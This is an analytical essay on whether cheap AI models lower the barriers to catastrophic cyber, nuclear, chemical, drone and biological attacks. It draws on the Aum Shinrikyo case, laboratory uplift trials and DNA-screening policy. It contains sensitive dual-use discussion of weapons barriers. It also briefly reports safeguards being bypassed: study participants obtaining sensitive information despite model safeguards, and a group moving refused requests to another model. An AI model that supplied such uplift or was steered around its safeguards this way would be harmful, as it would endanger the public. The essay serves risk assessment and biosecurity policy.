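A cyberattack could meet California's threshold of $1 billion in damage to property from a single incident. NotPetya did $10 billion of damage, though it is unclear how much of that was to property rather than lost business. Large thefts also come close. In late October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars, but Lambert warns against reading much into this because the industry has a long history of hacks.

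To match NotPetya, attackers would need a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, a way to spread quickly, and no interest in being paid. A cheap model may soon supply most of the skill involved, and none of these things requires a state. But the law might not cover such an attack if people supervised the model as they do in the campaigns the FBI describes.

An attack could also cross the threshold by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, for instance by shutting down several hospitals or a city's electricity in winter. Breaking into one badly defended hospital's network looks feasible with current models. Keeping enough services down for long enough to harm that many people is harder, because staff can fall back on paper records, generators and manual controls.

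Bostrom's threshold is much further away. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so NotPetya cost less than 0.01 per cent of it. To halve output for more than a decade, attackers would have to do the damage of about 6,000 NotPetyas every year, or 16 a day. Long before that, companies would disconnect systems, restore backups and replace the software that kept failing. The websites that limited access during the PHP scare took a milder step of this kind within days.

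The arithmetic could be wrong if damage does not simply add up. A long, continent-wide power cut would also stop water, fuel and food supplies, and could kill enormous numbers of people. But to keep the power off for months, attackers would have to destroy large equipment faster than engineers could replace or bypass it, at many plants with different machines, in many countries. Two capable states spent years on Stuxnet, which broke a tenth of the centrifuges at one site. A model that could prepare an attack like that for any plant, from public information and without testing on real equipment, would change this judgement more than any further fall in token prices.

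A weakness in the encryption that most of the internet shares would also be different, because one discovery could expose millions of systems at once. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods, see no immediate threat to the public, and say the newer American standards are unaffected. If open-weight models catch up at the usual pace, organisations have perhaps half a year to switch to those standards before others can use them to look for the same weaknesses. Widespread theft and disruption would meet Bostrom's definition only if they led to lasting physical destruction or a decade of failed recovery.

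## Which weapons still need materials, industrial plant and an organisation?

Nuclear, chemical and drone attacks all need physical things that a model cannot supply. Even with easy access to expert advice, anyone who wanted a nuclear bomb would still have to make, buy or steal the material for it. A group that wanted chemical weapons would need large amounts of the right ingredients and a way to spread the product. A drone attacker would need the drones, something for them to carry, and people to launch them.

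Most of the evidence on how far AI lowers these barriers is expert opinion. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which included interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Most of the core questions on nuclear weapons were answered by 20 to 42 people, and most of those on chemical weapons by 17 to 34. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people who already have skill and resources much more than it helps novices. The survey came before Kimi K3 and the closed models of 2026, so it probably underrates the advice AI can now give. Its judgements about materials should have aged better, because they depend much less on how capable the model is.

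### Nuclear weapons

The science behind nuclear weapons is fairly simple and well documented, according to Bajema and Zarka, though design details are secret. The main obstacle is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making it takes a large plant and years of practical experience. AI can help engineers design parts, run simulations and operate a plant more efficiently, but they still have to build the plant.

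In 2018, the American government expected a small new plant to enrich uranium for military use to cost between $3.1 billion and $11.3 billion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Declaring more U.S. weapon-grade uranium excess could delay the need to build* (2018). At the rental prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, $3.1 billion would pay for a thousand long-task agents for about 60 years, so free advice would save only a small part of the cost of such a project.

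A secret plant could be much cheaper, since its builders would ignore most of the standards an American plant has to meet. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this partly on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. If he is right, most states without nuclear weapons lack them because of political choice, treaties and the fear of getting caught. Advice from a cheap AI model might shorten a state's programme by some months or years, but it would not make many more states able to run one.

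A gang or a cult is far less capable than a state. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than $1 billion and wanted a nuclear weapon. It bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium and looked for weapons in the former Soviet Union, but never got a bomb. A group that stole fissile material would not need an enrichment plant. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help such a group find weaknesses in physical security, but the group would still have to get past the guards.

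AI might also make the material cheaper to produce. Gas centrifuges did this without AI, using roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the older plants they replaced. Another improvement of that size would do more to spread nuclear weapons than any amount of advice, but there is no public evidence that AI has found one. The experts in the survey expected 3D printing and robotics to help a little with the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, but doubted they would help much with the most sensitive parts. Bajema and Zarka do list smaller plants and less detectable waste among the developments to watch. A plant that was easier to hide would matter even if it cost just as much, because fear of discovery helps restrain states.

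### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons need much less industrial plant than nuclear ones, and ordinary industry uses some of the same ingredients and equipment. Governments control the most important ingredients, called precursors, but Bajema and Zarka's experts thought AI could help a buyer find suppliers and get round export controls, so this barrier is weaker than the nuclear one. Unlike a germ, a chemical does not multiply, so an attacker who wants to kill thousands needs a lot of it, and suppliers and police notice large orders more easily. The attacker must also handle the product without dying and spread it effectively.

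The best-known evidence that AI could design new chemical weapons comes from an American drug company. In 2022 its scientists reported that they had set their drug-design software to look for toxic compounds instead of avoiding them, and that it had generated thousands within hours. The experiment showed how easily a helpful tool can become dangerous, but not that anyone could make the compounds, store them or use them as weapons.

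More toxic chemicals would not help most attackers much, because the old ones are toxic enough. A new design would lower the physical barrier only if people could make it from common ingredients with simpler equipment. The experts thought AI could help find alternative ways of making known agents, which is a step in that direction, but this was opinion rather than a test result. They were more doubtful about robots. Automation in chemistry lags behind automation in biology, because the reactions are complex and safety still requires people.

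### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of how far money and staff can take a non-state group. It began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and at its peak had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at more than $1 billion and found that it had recruited scientists and technical experts to develop weapons. Much of what outsiders know about the weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult.

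Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* suggests that this defeat led the cult to try to start the apocalypse itself.

That year, members drove trucks around the Tokyo area spraying a liquid that they hoped contained a deadly bacterial toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. The cult had sprayed the liquid even though it had shown no effects in mice. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill either. In the autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities.

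The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. The following year it released a large quantity of material over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no person was harmed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult also tried the toxin again in 1993 and failed again.

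Its chemists did better, making the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. The attack killed 8 people and injured 140, according to the Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. The cult had built a plant meant to produce tonnes of sarin a year, but an accident that summer put it out of use. The cult tried to recruit experienced Russian weapons engineers to restart it, but none came.

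By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid the cult, and its leaders knew. On 20 March, members released hastily made sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Nearly 1,000 of the injured needed hospital treatment, some for only a few hours.

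This attack was almost certainly a catastrophe by the measure of harm in California's law, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and the attackers had no AI. But Bostrom's threshold is much higher, at more than 80 million times the number of people who died in the attack.

### Would better advice have changed the outcome?

Many people find this history reassuring, because a billion-dollar cult with scientists and years to spare killed only 22 people in its two big attacks. It could also be read as alarming, because Aum had money, buildings, staff and determination, and perhaps lacked only the expertise that anyone can now get from a model.

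The cult's record gives this view considerable support. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and was not used to working with bacteria. His colleagues misjudged the wind and missed their targets. A good model would have caught some of these mistakes quickly. The search for Russian engineers suggests that the cult's leaders thought expertise was what they lacked. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the interview project, concludes that the cult's failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be more competent.

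Other failures had little to do with missing information. Aum did not order dangerous bacteria from a legitimate collection, apparently because investigators could have traced the order. It ended up with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Two members later said that the group knew this and hoped to make the strain dangerous, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond its abilities. If so, the group would have learned nothing new from a model that told it the strain was harmless.

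Practical skill was another problem. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the interview project, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his remarks and describes how senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Honest advice is of limited use in such an organisation. The cult might well have ignored a model's advice too, since it sprayed Tokyo with a liquid that its own mice had survived.

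Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that if one obstacle had not stopped the cult, another would have. Suppose a hypothetical plot has to get past five obstacles, with a 20 per cent chance at each. It succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If a model's advice raises the chance to 80 per cent at three of the obstacles and doesn't help with the other two, the plot succeeds about once in 50 attempts. Success is then 64 times as likely, but the plot still nearly always fails. That is fairly reassuring if only one group like Aum appears in a generation, and much less so if a hundred do.

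The alarming view is stronger for chemical weapons. Aum had already made a working nerve agent, and better engineering advice might have prevented the accident at its plant or improved the way it spread the agent. But that advice would not have removed the threat of a police raid, which forced the cult to rush. The reassuring view is stronger for biological weapons, at least for a group with Aum's skills.

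There are few other cases to learn from. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) notes that al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. It attributes the rarity of such attacks largely to how hard the weapons are to make and deploy. Bajema and Zarka put more weight on motive, since few groups have moved from interest in these weapons to real work on them. If they are right, the small number of attacks is weaker evidence that the weapons are hard to make, because hardly anyone has made a sustained attempt.

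### What an organisation adds, and what it costs

An organisation can divide the work, with one person buying equipment, another running the laboratory and a third raising money. It can hide purchases behind legitimate businesses and keep going after failures that would make most individuals give up. Aum's weapons programmes lasted about five years. Early crimes helped hold its leadership together, because members who had taken part in a killing could not safely leave. About a dozen insiders carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often, it seems, without knowing what they were for.

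Each extra person may also talk, make a mistake or attract the attention of the police. If each member of a plot has a 2 per cent chance a year of giving it away, a group of 12 has about a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years, compared with 74 per cent for a group of three. Aum survived as long as it did partly because the Japanese police were, in the words of the interview project, "remarkably lax". Even so, occasional police action made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times.

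This arithmetic suggests that AI could help a plot most by reducing the number of people it needs. Agents can already do much of an organisation's desk work, such as research, planning, correspondence and accounts, and they don't quarrel with the leader or go to the police. If they let three people do the work of 12, the plot becomes much harder to detect, even if their advice is no better than a human expert's.

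Weapons programmes involve less desk work than scam centres in which most staff chat with victims. People have to collect deliveries, maintain equipment, handle dangerous materials and drive trucks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that advanced operations need trust, coordination, security, money and real-world experience, and that AI does not replace the organisation that supplies them. It also predicts that AI will help small groups do tasks that once needed larger ones. Both claims can be true because an AI agent can take over a task without giving the group an experienced technician or a member it can trust with a secret.

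Agents might hire people to do some of the physical work without telling them its purpose. Aum's ordinary members often did not know the purpose of their work either. Hiring people would bring back part of the risk of detection, since contractors and suppliers can report an odd request.

Robots could eventually do the handling as well. Bajema and Zarka say that AI could do more hands-on tasks in the future as developers combine it with robots, possibly including humanoid ones, but they warn that automated equipment creates a need for new practical skills. Robots would remove much of the need for staff if they could repair their own plant and cope with spills, but not if they needed an engineer every week.

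### Drones

Ordinary shops sell small drones, so an attacker needs no rare materials or special plant. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that drones will mainly let small groups attack chosen targets from a distance, at a scale well below catastrophe. Armies need accurate weapons because hitting the wrong target harms them militarily and politically, but many terrorists will accept a weapon that can only roughly tell one kind of target from another. An open-weight model running on the drone may be good enough for that. Fishman expects such attacks within a few years.

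This is a forecast, and Fishman acknowledges a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers. But the forecast fits what terrorists have done so far. CSIS reports that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that groups usually adopt technology only after others have shown that it works. The war in Ukraine has now shown this for drones, but nobody has shown it for AI-designed chemicals.

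One reason to expect mass killing by autonomous drones is that they need no pilots. Flying a thousand piloted drones at once takes about a thousand trained people, whereas one person could in principle direct a thousand autonomous ones. If factories can make autonomous drones cheaply by the million, the number of deaths might depend only on how many an attacker can buy.

Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but an attacker would still need an organisation to kill many people with them. As a rough estimate, suppose each drone costs $500 and one in five kills somebody. Killing 1,000 people would take 5,000 drones, costing $2.5 million. A rich gang or cult could afford that, but it would also need 5,000 payloads, and governments control explosives much more tightly than they control drones. If each drone took ten minutes to prepare for launch, 20 people would need about 42 hours to prepare them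 all, and they would need somewhere to work unnoticed.

An attacker would need about 6 billion drones, costing $3 trillion, to reach Bostrom's threshold. Only a great industrial power could attempt that, and its victims would start shooting down drones and taking shelter long before the attack was complete. Mass-produced autonomous weapons could therefore kill thousands of people, or far more if a state used them, but they would not enable small groups to devastate civilisation.

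In a more extreme scenario, the drones are the size of bees and a single shipping container holds 20 million of them. That leaves each drone less than two cubic centimetres for its motor, battery, sensors, computer and weapon. Nobody has publicly shown a machine like this. If somebody designed one, making 20 million would take a precision factory, though the design might then spread to many factories.

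AI is more likely to lower the physical barrier for drones than for nuclear or chemical weapons. Drone parts are consumer goods, engineers can test new designs quickly, and factories already use robots for much of this assembly. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, which shows how cheap mass production can be, but it is a state with an arms industry and foreign suppliers. Most of the fall in cost so far has come from ordinary manufacturing, and nobody has measured how much AI adds.

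A small attack could also do far more harm than its payload alone could if it released dangerous material that someone else had already made. CSIS treats the use of AI and drones against sites that hold chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material as an immediate risk. The attacker would not need to buy precursors or build a plant, so the main physical barrier would be the site's defences.

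## Do laboratory skill and supplies still block biological attacks?

A biological attack could avoid most of the constraints on other attacks. It needs no enrichment plant or fleet of drones, and if the disease spreads from person to person, a single release might reach even Bostrom's threshold. It also needs very little computing. In the main laboratory trial on this subject, the heaviest AI user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $14 at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

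Materials are a weaker barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that most biological equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly, so anyone who wants a biological weapon faces only a shortage of expertise. The argument that the number of capable actors will stay small therefore rests mostly on skill and, to a lesser extent, on checks on suppliers.

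### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on skill comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone.

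Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

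Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would turn up about three times in four (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
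|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task 1 | 69% | 55% |
| Core task 2 | 16% | 18% |
| Core task 3 | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-on task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. On core task 1, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

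The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners five times as successful, but it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

Participants found the models less useful than they had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of the models did no better on core task 1 than lighter users. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images.

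In some ways, the participants had easier work than a real attacker would. They did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, and they did simplified tasks separately instead of as one project. But they were also at a disadvantage, because they had to stop after 156 hours, could not ask anyone for help, and had nothing at stake beyond their pay and a bonus.

### What forecasters expected

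In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of people with the internet alone and 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks.

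The superforecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because the work feels easy to people who do it every day. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

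The forecasters expected the risk of an outbreak to rise with beginners' success in the laboratory, but less than proportionally. If half of the participants had completed the core tasks, instead of about 5 per cent, the median estimate of the risk would have been 1.3 per cent. That is roughly a fourfold rise in risk for a tenfold rise in success. This may be partly because the estimate includes accidents at professional laboratories, which have little to do with how well beginners perform. The forecasters may also have thought that most people who could do the work would lack something else, such as supplies or the wish to kill.

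They predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7 per cent of people with AI would finish in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

A November 2026 reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, challenges many people's conclusion that the result proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. The reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), draws on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

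They concentrated on core task 2, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original data, 60 people in the AI group had asked for materials, 56 of them for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the others appeared to have made a good plan and then failed at the lab work.

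According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had asked for several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. That left only 29 who had reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, about twice what the original data implied for that stage.

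Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the models, which often gave wrong advice about this choice. They find that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more, because beginners often do not know what details to include.

By a rough calculation, correct advice on this one planning choice might have doubled the success rate, but about nine in ten beginners would still have failed within the eight weeks. If all 60 people who asked for materials had had a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 went on to complete all three core tasks. At the same rate, about eight of the 77 beginners, or 11 per cent, would have done so. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly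 were probably more capable in other ways too.

The calculation leaves out any help that newer models could give with the other tasks. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. One of the senior authors, writing for METR, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, about as much as a leading written test of biological ability. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. He recommends a new trial every six months.

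### Much larger gains on paper

AI helps beginners far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the fourfold gain in accuracy cited in Zhang's study of threat actors. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87.

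On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as well as they could. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

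Participants in this study and in the Active Site trial used much the same generation of models, so newer technology can't explain why the gain was fourfold in this study and about 1.4 times in the trial. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks. Someone answering a written question can copy a correct answer from the model, but someone in a laboratory has to turn that answer into a long series of actions and notice when one of them goes wrong.

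Smaller studies fit the same pattern. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a laboratory pilot with ten beginners in 2025 and saw some improvement with AI, but the group was too small to show whether the improvement was real. Written tests of AI models are becoming less useful as a warning. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the questions no longer distinguish one leading model from another. Recent gains have come mostly on the hard questions that researchers think are most relevant to real risks.

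### Trained biologists

A trained biologist has much of the skill that the beginners lacked, and can spot a model's mistake before acting on it. AI companies have tested how much their models help such people and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

In early 2024, OpenAI tested 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates, giving half of each group access to GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Later models helped more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that experts who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology exercise as experts with the internet alone. In tests for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available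 marks with AI and 37 per cent without it. Even their best plan had flaws, so the judges did not rate it fully workable.

All of these were exercises on paper. If experts lose as much of the gain in the laboratory as beginners seem to, the practical benefit would be modest. But they may lose less, because they already have the manual skills and can tell when advice is wrong. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that would settle the question. According to the METR post, such a trial would be hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

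Some researchers conclude that experts are the group to watch. Experts know what to ask, so they can use a new ability as soon as a model has it. A government that waited for beginners to succeed in a trial might learn of the danger long after experts had begun to benefit. Two past cases give this view some support. The FBI attributed the letter attacks that killed five Americans in 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, and the people who ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes had scientific training.

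Recent cases support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. All five involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). One group took its request to another company's model after Claude refused to help.

The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work was linked to a weapons programme. The same research can lead to a vaccine, and scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable may simply want the best tools. The cases are also a biased sample, because filters designed to detect advanced biology will mostly catch people who know it.

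Beginners are worth watching because they far outnumber experts. If one American in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 340 such people, and on average fewer than one would have a doctorate in biology. A small increase in beginners' chances of success could therefore matter as much as a large increase in experts' chances.

Many people fall between the two groups. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. Someone who earned such a degree ten years ago has handled the equipment and knows the vocabulary, but lacks the specialist knowledge that models are good at supplying. AI may change these people's abilities the most, but the published studies provide very little evidence about them.

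### How deep does tacit knowledge go?

The trials measure what beginners can do in weeks. What they could do with more time depends on how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire, and specialists disagree sharply about that.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that laboratory skill is a major barrier. She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. In one case, a Soviet plant received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside the staff. Achieving production took five years, including three spent adapting the process to local conditions.

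Experienced scientists also took years to learn weapons work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that leading virologists at a new Soviet institute needed about five years, even with specialists to train them. Former American weapons scientists told her they had needed about two decades. In her account, expertise with one pathogen is of little use with another, so a group that fails with one and switches has to start again.

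She thinks people underestimate the barrier because they picture tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down. Some of it is physical skill that people don't know they have. Some is spread across the members of a team and is lost when the team breaks up. A model's instructions are still only text, and a beginner can't tell which ones are wrong.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that critics are treating very different skills as one. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a long procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has described takes years. They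 accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to a dangerous result requires only basic skills.

As evidence that such skills are common, they cite the number of biology graduates and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. This shows that many people can learn laboratory work, although most of these students have teachers and a place to practise.

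The two sides disagree partly because they have different weapons in mind. State programmes wanted weapons they could make in bulk, store for years and deliver reliably. Someone trying to start a pandemic would not need all of that, so the decades that states spent are a poor guide to how long that person would take. The states' experience is more relevant to attacks with diseases that do not spread between people.

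But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also give a reason to distrust experts who call the work easy. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. Former American scientists did the same. The virologists who overestimated Active Site's beginners seem to have made a similar mistake, and the SecureBio scientists, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, could be making it too.

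The Active Site trial partly supports each side. Hong and colleagues had expected core task 1 to be hard because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners who had only the internet succeeded. The low rate for all three core tasks fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view better. But the trial's 156 hours are about a month of full-time work, and Jia and colleagues say that reliable laboratory work takes weeks to months to learn, so the low rate does not contradict them. A trial lasting six months would be a much better test.

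In the reanalysis, people with AI followed wrong advice because they could not recognise it, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. But if newer models give correct advice instead, beginners no longer need to recognise those particular errors.

Other researchers are divided. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but written instructions are more useful in chemistry than in work with living things. Harvard's Belfer Center also thinks models can replace some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. But the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled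 biological threats* stresses that any design still needs repeated physical testing, and calls the move from computer to laboratory a significant pinch point.

On this evidence, lack of skill probably still stops most beginners, mainly by slowing them down. It is a much weaker barrier to someone who has months to practise, and models are helping people avoid the mistakes that once wasted those months. For trained biologists, skill may not be the limiting factor.

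### Supplies and services

Supplier checks apply to beginners and professors alike. The most important checks are on orders for synthetic DNA, which companies custom-make for laboratories around the world. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is.

For years, the industry's screening was mostly voluntary. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how presidents and legislators in the United States took up the issue, with support from both parties and from companies that want a legal standard. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its terms.

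Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and run mock attacks to see whether suppliers and their software catch dangerous orders.

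The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to police their own staff.

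Two bipartisan bills in Congress would require screening by law, and NTI wants a combined version to cover every supplier in the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. Hopkins expects American rules to have some effect abroad in any case, because foreign companies will have to meet them to sell to American laboratories.

It is too early to measure how well the new system works. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial. The funder wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Present coverage may be well below these targets.

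Controls on other supplies can help even when they do not stop a purchase. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls push a secret programme to buy from many sources, and the pieces may not work well together. The programme must then run more experiments to make them fit, which demands more of the skill it lacks. A good model could help with some of this work, but the programme would still have to carry out the experiments.

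Laboratory services could weaken the skill barrier more than any model's advice. Contract laboratories do experiments for paying customers, and automated laboratories use robots for much of the handling, so a customer of either would not need manual skill or years of practice. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites work by OpenAI in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory to make a common method of producing proteins cheaper and more productive.

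But customers would have to send their instructions to a company that can read them, ask what they are for and refuse. Contract and automated laboratories also have to follow the same laws on dangerous pathogens as other laboratories. In the United States, any laboratory that holds the pathogens the government restricts most tightly must register, and staff with access to them must pass a federal security check. If robots take over the work that beginners now fail at, providers' checks on their customers will have to supply much of the protection that a shortage of skill provides today.

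## How many actors are left once every requirement is counted?

Computing, skill, materials and organisation each stop some of the people who have a dangerous model. To estimate how many remain, start with everyone who has access and remove those who fail each requirement in turn:

capable actors = actors with access × share with enough computing × share of those with the skill × share of those with the materials × share of those with the organisation

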